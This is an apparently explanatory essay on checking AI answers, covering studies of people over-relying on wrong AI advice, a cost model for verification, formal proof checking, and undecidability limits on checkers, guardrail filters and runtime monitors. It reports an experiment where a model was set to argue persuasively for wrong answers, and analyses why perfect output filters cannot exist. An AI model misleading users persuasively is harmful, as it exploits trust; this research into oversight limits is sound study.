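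The team had mixed 143 test sentences in with the rest. It had planted errors in 120 of them, for example by misstating a source's findings, and had confirmed that the other 23 were correct. The students knew about the hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they still judged only 60.8% of the test sentences correctly.

The students judged 87 sentences correctly, so they caught between 53% and 73% of the 120 planted errors. The lower figure (64 errors) applies if they recognised all 23 error-free sentences, and the higher figure (87 errors) applies if they recognised none.

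The students did much better when they had somebody else's reasoning to examine. They went over the same sentences again, this time with a verdict and reasons from an AI fact-checker, and with a warning that it could be wrong. The paper's percentages imply these results for the first such round:

| | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right at first | 64 sentences, all still right afterwards | 23 sentences, 4 changed to wrong |
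| Student wrong at first | 40 sentences, 32 corrected | 16 sentences, none corrected |

The students finished the round with 80% right, compared with 73% for the AI alone. Two more rounds with better fact-checkers brought them to about 86% and then 90.9%. No group rechecked the sentences without AI, so some of this gain may have come simply from looking again. When the student and the AI made the same mistake, it always went uncorrected (bottom right cell).

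### How readily do people accept wrong answers?

Huang's students knew their subject and had been told to be critical. Other people accept wrong answers more readily. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Some worked alone, and others could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People working alone got 45.8% right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

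People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. This may be partly because people who are stuck have little to lose by following advice. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This raised the rejection rate for wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%.

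Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, examined whether people learn from an assistant's record. Students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In one experiment, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer with every student.

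| Model's record on the first four questions | Students persuaded, with feedback after each question | Students persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference in the last column may be due to chance. Students adjusted to the model's record only if they learned the right answers, which nobody can supply for an open question. The model was told to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant's mistakes may be less likely to mislead people.

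### Do explanations, citations and stated confidence help?

An explanation gives the reader something to check, but it also makes an answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured both effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They showed 308 American adults AI answers, written in advance, to eight factual questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last column of the table shows people's average accuracy across the right and wrong AI answers.

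| What people saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

No one in the study by Kim and colleagues did much better than chance. The study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why people who saw no explanation or sources agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. However, people agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

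When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding sources made people less likely to agree with it, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so anyone who opened one had a chance of spotting the mistake. Citations aren't always this reliable. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised people's trust even when they were random, and that trust was lower among people who checked them. A large American experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found that incorrect and invented links also raised trust. Citations are therefore useful mainly to readers who open them.

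According to Kim and colleagues' review of earlier work, some ways of expressing an AI's uncertainty help people decide when to rely on its answer and others don't. Even the best wording can't help much if the model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. AI advice may also make people more reluctant to admit they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

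### Trusting a system and relying on an answer

In an influential 2004 paper on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Otherwise, people trust the system too much and use it where it fails, or trust it too little and miss out on useful help. Lee and See used the term resolution for how closely trust follows differences in ability. Someone who trusts an assistant equally on spelling and on tax law has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average.

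Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is a decision about a particular answer. A pharmacist can trust a colleague completely and still recheck a child's dose, because a mistake could do serious harm. Someone who distrusts Claude can still rely on the factors it gives for RSA-896 after checking that their product is RSA-896.

In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback, students thought the always-right assistant was wrong less often than the always-wrong one, rating them 3.0 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale. But the two were about equally persuasive on the fifth question, where the always-right assistant persuaded 90% of students and the always-wrong one persuaded 89%.

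### When is a check worth its cost?

Suppose an answer has a chance e of being wrong, a check would catch the error with probability c, and catching it would avoid a loss L. On average the check saves e × c × L, so it is worth doing if

e × c × L > cost of the check

If 5% of answers are wrong, a check catches 60% of errors, and each missed error loses $2,000, then checking an answer saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60 on average. If 2% of answers are wrong, it saves $24. A check that costs $40 is therefore worth doing at the 5% error rate but not at 2%.

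A second check is worth less than the first. If the first reader catches 60% of the errors, about 2% of the answers that pass are still wrong, so a second reader with the same catch rate is worth about $25. This assumes the second reader doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first. False alarms also reduce a check's value. If a reader rejects 3% of correct answers and replacing each one costs $500, the first check loses about $14 of its $60 value.

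Expert checks can be expensive. Huang's project took more than 400 hours for 944 sentences, or at least 25 minutes per sentence over all rounds. The team paid an average of $30 an hour, so each sentence cost about $13. If 5% of sentences were wrong, even a check that caught every error would be worthwhile only where an error would cost more than about $250.

Sometimes the best choice is to do without the answer. In the 5% example, the check misses 40% of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of $40. An answer worth only $30 to the user is therefore not worth using, even after the check.

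### Using random audits to find the error rate

To estimate e, an auditor can pick past answers at random and check them thoroughly. Suppose the auditor examines 200 answers and finds errors in six. If the audit catches only 60% of errors, there were probably about ten, which gives an error rate of 5%. The catch rate can itself come from planted errors like Huang's. Six errors are not many to go on, though. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 10.7%, so a check on a new answer could be worth as little as $28 or as much as $128. (If the auditor finds no errors at all, the rule of three gives an upper bound.)

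Sentences have to be selected at random to estimate a report's error rate. In Huang's test set, 27% of the sentences were unsupported, excluding the planted errors. This is not the error rate of the reports, because the team favoured important sentences and ones an AI had flagged as doubtful.

Audits also provide the feedback that Jones's students needed. But those students got feedback after every question, and occasional audits might not be enough to change people's habits.

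An average error rate can be misleading when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose an assistant has given 1,000 answers and, as before, the catch rate is 60% and the loss is $2,000.

| Questions | Answers | Errors | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 9 | $12 |
| Hard | 100 | 40 | $480 |
| All | 1,000 | 49 | $59 |

If a check costs $40, a user who relies on the average error rate would check every answer, for a net saving of $18,800. Checking only the hard answers would save $44,000. A user whose first questions were all easy would see an error rate of 1%, conclude that checking isn't worthwhile, and then accept hard answers that are wrong 40% of the time.

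Something similar happened in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, in which students did get feedback. The students had felt sure about the first four questions and unsure about the fifth. After answering the first four correctly, the model persuaded 23 of the 24 students (96%) to whom it gave a wrong fifth answer.

The catch rate may also be lower on hard questions. When the students were initially unsure of an answer, the model persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. Auditors should therefore sample easy and hard questions separately. They cannot do this for open problems unless the answers come with something people can check.

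### Is trusting a machine-checked proof an appeal to authority?

People can check a formal proof, or at least have a computer check it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay for the website Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts theorems verified in Lean but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman does not claim to know that OpenAI's new results are true until after studying them and becoming personally convinced.

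Friedman's argument starts from Descartes, who resolved to accept only what entirely convinced him. This is impractical in most of life, but mathematicians can come close because their subject doesn't depend on the senses. They also learn by doubting. In an example Friedman borrows from David Bessis, someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a third, and soon becomes convinced that there can't be one. The proof checker Lean automates the doubting, but reading its result doesn't give anyone this experience.

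Telescopes show known objects correctly and agree with one another, and we understand their optics, so we don't usually call it an appeal to authority when an astronomer believes one. The evidence for the proof checker Lean is similar, since its separately written kernels agree. Anyone with a large enough computer can also repeat Lean's check, whereas an authority may ask to be believed without offering a way to check.

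Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis haven't repeated the work themselves, so Friedman is right that they are trusting those who have. But mathematicians also trust others whenever they cite a theorem whose proof they haven't read. If such trust could never give knowledge, very few mathematicians would know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, because few have studied its proof in full.

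People who study a proof can also be wrongly convinced by it. Huang's students missed at least a quarter of the planted errors in their own fields, and a mathematician can overlook a gap in a long argument. For deciding only whether a theorem follows from the axioms, agreement among several independent kernels seems better evidence than one person's careful reading. Friedman's standard makes more sense as advice on how to do mathematics than as a definition of knowledge.

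People still have to study the statement themselves, because Lean takes it as given. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) examines ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that people had to check took up 55.6 kilobytes, which a specialist can read. But the statements contained 218 definitions written for these results, and four weeks later experts still disagreed about whether one of the statements meant what OpenAI claimed. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends this division of labour in general, with a person checking the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checking the long, mechanical part.

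### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

The first odd numbers always add up to a square. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². Someone who learns this from a reliable checker can know that it is true without knowing why. A picture of dots shows why. Adding a border of seven dots along two sides of a three-by-three square makes it four by four, and each larger square needs a border with two more dots than the last. Unlike the statement about odd numbers, the picture also suggests that the same idea works for cubes. Growing a cube layer by layer takes 1, 7, 19 and 37 small blocks, which add up to 64 = 4³.

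DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think that mathematics depends on this kind of understanding. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising it until it becomes part of how they think. DeMillo and Lipton describe OpenAI's release of 722 papers as industrial pollution because it uses up the limited attention that this process needs. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) takes the opposite view. It responds to a joke that nobody could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and argues that the whole purpose of a system like Lean is to separate a theorem's validity from anyone's understanding of it.

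These views can be reconciled. Lean can show that a theorem is true before anyone understands the proof, though mathematicians may not be able to do much with the theorem until someone does. DeMillo and Lipton are persuasive that attention is scarce, but that is no reason to doubt a result that Lean has checked.

How much people need to understand an AI's answer, beyond knowing that it is correct, depends on what they want to do with it. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which an AI has produced a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but nobody understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously take it. They are probably right, since the patient needs the treatment to work and the trial is good evidence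 that it does. But a researcher who wants to adapt the treatment to a different cancer, which the trial didn't cover, would need to know why it works.

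## What can no checker do?

Better models or more careful readers might have prevented many of the failures described so far. Other failures can't be prevented, because mathematicians have proved that certain kinds of checker can't exist. The oldest of these results is about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

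### Why no program can predict every program

Suppose somebody had written a program H that always gave the right answer. One could use it to build another program, D, whose input is the text of some program p:

1. D asks H whether p would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If H answers that p would stop, D runs forever.
3. If H answers that p would run forever, D stops.

D can be given its own text as input. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

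If a program stops after a million steps, anyone can confirm this by running it for a million steps, so the number of steps is a certificate that it stops. But *CWM* (2025), a report on an AI model trained on records of running programs, points out that a run of finite length can't show that a program never stops. No other kind of certificate can cover every program that runs forever, either. If one did, a checker could alternate between running the program and trying possible certificates until one of the two succeeded. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

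Some famous conjectures can be restated as questions about whether a program halts. For example, a program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that isn't the sum of two primes. It would run forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input (if it gives one), as long as some programs have the property and others don't. An example is sorting every list correctly. Suppose a checker could decide this for every program. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, one could write a new program that

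1. runs p on x and ignores the result
2. then sorts its own input by a method known to work.

If p stops on x, the new program sorts correctly, though perhaps slowly. If p runs forever, the new program never reaches the second step and sorts nothing. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore solve the halting problem. The same argument works for other properties, with a program that has the property in the second step. (If programs that never produce any output have the property, the second step needs a program that lacks it.)

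Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. A checker can easily decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

### What remains possible

Rice's theorem still allows many kinds of checking. Anyone can test whether a particular output is in order. A proof checker can check every step of a supplied proof, because the proof has finitely many steps. People can also prove particular programs correct, as with the sorting program and its loop invariant.

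People can also prove that particular programs never stop. Suppose a program starts with the number 5 and keeps subtracting 2 until it reaches exactly 0. It goes to 3, 1, −1 and so on, but never reaches 0, because subtracting 2 from an odd number always leaves an odd number. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests AI models on questions of this kind, using C programs from a software verification competition. To guard against lucky guesses, a model that answers "runs forever" must also supply a witness, a description of an endless run that software can check.

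A checker that may answer "I can't tell" can be sound, but there will always be cases it can't settle. We can find one by changing D so that it stops if the checker answers "runs forever" and otherwise runs forever, and then giving D its own text. A sound checker can't answer "runs forever", because D would then stop, and it can't answer "stops", because D would then run forever. It has to answer "I can't tell", so D runs forever. Having proved this, we could add the case to the checker, but the same method would produce a new case that the improved checker can't settle.

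In practice, a company can reject every AI-written program that comes without a valid proof of correctness, though this means rejecting some correct programs too.

### Truths without proofs

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems about any consistent formal system that includes the arithmetic of whole numbers and whose axioms a program can list. The first is that some statement in the system's language can be neither proved nor disproved within the system. The second is that the system can't prove its own consistency.

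A version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements. If it could prove every true statement of the form "program p runs forever", its proofs would be certificates for all programs that run forever, but we have seen that no kind of certificate covers them all. So at least one program runs forever, but the system cannot prove that it does.

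A proof checker like Lean's kernel can be sound and accept every valid proof, yet some true statements will have no proof for it to check. Adding such a statement as an axiom makes that statement provable, but the larger system has unprovable truths of its own. A long, failed search for a proof does not show that none exists, although people can occasionally prove that none does. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

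Even for provable statements, no computable function limits how long the shortest proof can be. Suppose there were such a function f, so that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. To find out whether a statement is provable, one could then

1. compute f(n)
2. list every string of symbols up to that length
3. check whether any of them is a valid proof of the statement.

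We can apply this to the statement "p stops on x", again in a system that proves only truths. If p stops, we can turn a record of its run into a proof. If p runs forever, the statement is false, so it has no proof. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, so f can't exist.

For any computable function, however fast it grows, there is a provable statement whose proofs are all longer than the function's value at the statement's length. Even a short statement's shortest proof might be too long to store on all the computers on Earth combined. This means no general rule can determine when an AI should stop looking for a proof, though the theorem doesn't show that statements people care about have such long proofs.

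### Can a filter block every false answer?

Companies put filters between their models and their users. A filter that blocked every false answer and passed every true one would be a checker that is both sound and complete. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when a perfect filter can exist, for falsehoods or for anything else that a company might forbid. They assume that

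- the model can produce every finite string of symbols, given the right prompt and random choices
- the policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings
- the filter is a program that always finishes, and either blocks or passes each output.

Under these assumptions, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. If there is such an algorithm, the filter can run it. Conversely, a perfect filter would provide such an algorithm. To decide whether a string is forbidden, the algorithm would run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produced that string, then check whether the filter blocked it. The first assumption guarantees that this search ends.

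If no algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a list of exceptions could correct any finite number of them. A filter that blocks every forbidden string therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A filter can perfectly enforce a ban on certain phrases, but not a ban on all false statements about whole numbers. This is because one can write "program p runs forever" as a statement about whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide for every p whether that statement is true. By a version of Rice's theorem, no filter can perfectly enforce a ban on programs that perform some harmful action either. However, a monitor that watches a program as it runs can enforce this last ban exactly if it sees each action before it happens and can stop it, because it doesn't have to predict what the program will do later. This doesn't help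 when the harmful action is delivering a forbidden text, because the monitor then has to decide whether the text is forbidden.

Real models don't satisfy the first assumption, since their outputs have a maximum length. Only finitely many strings fit within that length, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists, and a perfect filter could check each output against it. Amer and colleagues acknowledge this but prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can construct such filters for every length, so a perfect filter may exist that nobody knows how to build.

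A filter can be wrong about infinitely many possible outputs and still very rarely make a mistake in use. For any pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one less than once in a million outputs. It passes the permitted outputs in a large enough finite set and blocks everything else. Again, there may be no general way to construct it.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) draws a much broader conclusion from the same mathematics, that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". One of its proofs shows that any model that answers yes or no to every halting question must be wrong infinitely often. This is correct, but a model that can decline to answer doesn't have to be wrong at all. Another proof lists all models and all questions, and defines the right answer to each question as one that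 the corresponding model doesn't give. Every model then makes at least one mistake, but only because the right answer was defined to contradict it, so the proof has little bearing on whether a model can answer chemistry questions correctly.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every AI system that modifies itself, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system's safety can be certified to last only if its behaviour has stopped changing. This seems too strong, because developers could refuse any modification that has not been proven to preserve the property. That rule would also block some harmless improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice, but the system could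 still change.

### What does a time limit change?

The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers, because their time and memory are limited. A checker can find out whether a program stops within t steps by running it for t steps. If a program's entire state fits into m bits and it receives no further input, it can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever.

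But 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could wait for a state to repeat. Limiting the length of proofs has the same drawback. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ strings of 100 symbols to try. Proof search programs skip nearly all of them, but whether some method is fast in every case is a form of the P versus NP question.

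Sometimes a proof avoids the exponential work. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 10²² years. A short proof can show that the program is correct for every pair. For other problems, an interactive proof can spare the checker, but not the solver, the exponential work.

Some problems take exponential time to solve, whatever the method. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem: computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. If a program could predict what any program does in t steps, using far fewer than t steps, one could build a second program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite within t steps. So there is no general shortcut for finding out what a program does in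 a trillion steps.

### Is a language model too slow to check hard answers?

*Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) uses the time hierarchy theorem to argue that language models can neither do nor check tasks above a certain complexity. A model that processes N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs roughly N² × d operations, whatever the tokens mean. For example, a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if the prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate".

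The argument is somewhat convincing for a model that must answer immediately. A judge model that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect" does a limited amount of computation before it answers, and some questions need more.

But a model that reasons before answering computes again for every token it writes. The Llama model's figure comes to about 6.4 billion operations per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times as many as reading the prompt. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this extra computation helps, partly because each token still comes from the same limited operation, and a single step of the task may require more than that. However, programmers can break any algorithm into small steps, which is how ordinary processors carry out long calculations. Amer and colleagues mention that idealised language models with unlimited context or external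 memory can carry out any computation.

Their other reason is that models can't write enough tokens for many tasks, and this is sometimes true. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 40 discs this takes more than a trillion moves, too many for a model or a person to write out. But this doesn't imply that a model must fail at every task that takes n³ steps.

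External tools weaken the argument further. A model can write a ten-line program that multiplies two large matrices, and the computer then performs the n³ multiplications outside the model. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems might overcome the limits they describe, since their theorem is about individual models. Most current AI agents are composite systems in this sense because they can run programs.

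The claim about checking also wrongly assumes that checking an answer generally takes as long as finding it. Matrix multiplication is one of Sikka and Sikka's examples, and Freivalds' algorithm checks a product in about n² steps. Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. They count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare, but only because they rule out any shortcut. A standard method from 1962, which builds up the shortest routes through larger and larger groups of cities, takes about 400 million steps. David Applegate and colleagues used bounds from linear programming to certify a shortest route through 85,900 points.

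A model can easily work out how many strings of k tokens can be formed from n different tokens, because the answer is nᵏ and finding it doesn't require listing the strings. This task has been called impossible for a model on the grounds that listing them all takes exponential time.

### When true examples aren't enough

Unlimited computing power doesn't help if the available data fit more than one answer. Suppose a detector must determine whether a model ever produces falsehoods. It has a list of sets, one of which is the set of all truths, but the list doesn't show which one. The detector receives true statements one at a time, in an order that eventually includes every truth, and it can test whether the model could produce any given statement. After each true statement, it outputs a verdict on whether the model produces falsehoods. It succeeds "in the limit" if its verdicts are always right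 from some point on.

For example, let the truths be the multiples of an unknown whole number i. The detector can guess the largest value of i that fits the examples so far, which is their greatest common divisor. Finding any value that fits isn't enough, because 1 always fits. Suppose i is 6 and the model produces only multiples of 18, all of which are true.

| Examples so far | Detector's guess for i | Verdict on the model |
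|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | Produces falsehoods, such as 18 |
| 12, 30 | 6 | Produces no falsehoods |
| 12, 30, 48 | 6 | Produces no falsehoods |

The guess and the verdict are right from the second example on. But the detector can't confirm this, because the next example might have been 9, which would have changed the guess to 3.

No detector succeeds if the truths might be either all whole numbers or only the numbers from 1 to some unknown n. Suppose the model can produce every whole number, and a teacher shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly. The detector must eventually report that the model produces falsehoods, because 1 might be the only truth. The teacher then shows 2 until the detector reports falsehoods again, then 3, and so on. If the detector stops reporting falsehoods at some number n, it fails in the case where the truths are the numbers from 1 to n. Otherwise, the teacher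 ends up showing every whole number, so everything the model produces is true, yet the detector has reported falsehoods infinitely often.

In general, detection from true examples is possible for exactly those collections of sets where a learner could identify the set of truths. If a learner can identify the truths, a detector can compare the model's statements with them. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify the truths. The learner treats each set on the list as a model's output, discards sets that lack one of the examples, and runs the detector on the rest. The detector eventually flags sets that contain every truth plus some falsehoods, so the learner can settle on the first set that remains.

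E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that such identification is rarely possible. According to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), it fails for essentially any interesting collection that contains an infinite set. The multiples of i are an exception, because each multiple the learner sees narrows i down to that number's divisors. The paper contrasts Gold's result with a recent proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a learner can eventually produce new truths for any collection that can be listed. For instance, a learner that has seen 12 can safely produce 24, which is a multiple of i whatever i is. In this setting, unlike with factoring, producing right answers is easier than checking them.

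Labelled falsehoods make detection possible for every such collection. If every statement eventually appears with a correct label, the detector can report falsehoods as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the model could produce. This method never flags a truthful model and eventually flags every model that can produce a falsehood.

This gives some theoretical support to the use of expert labels, but it helps little with open questions. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a verdict of "no falsehoods so far" may be wrong for any length of time. Someone would also have to label every statement correctly, including answers that nobody knows. The theorem is about everything a model could ever say, so people may still be able to check a particular answer even where detection is impossible.

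### Four kinds of limit

These limits have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm settles every case | Whether a program ever stops | A proof from the solver, or a checker that may answer "I can't tell" |
| Every method, or every known one, is too slow | Whether a program with 300 bits of memory ever stops | Certificates, special structure in the problem, sometimes faster computers |
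| The data fit several answers | Whether a model produces falsehoods, judging only from true examples | Labelled falsehoods or new observations |
| The question has no precise specification | Whether a summary is fair | A person who decides what "fair" should mean |

A problem can move from one row to another. A memory limit moves the halting problem from the first row to the second, where it may still be impossible to solve in practice. Factoring would leave the second row if somebody found a fast method.

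The theorems are about precisely defined problems, so they don't apply to the last row. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that a checker can show that nothing is missing from an answer only if the question is formally specified. Substituting 0 and 1 into x³ = x confirms that both are solutions, but doesn't reveal that −1 is one too. Factoring x³ − x into x(x − 1)(x + 1) shows that these three are the only solutions. A doctor can check a diagnosis against a patient's test results, but has no comparable way to rule out every cause that nobody has thought of.

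Writing a specification for a vague question can make it checkable, but can also change the question. A company might define a fair summary as one that gives each side the same number of words. A program can check that, but a summary could pass while misrepresenting both sides.
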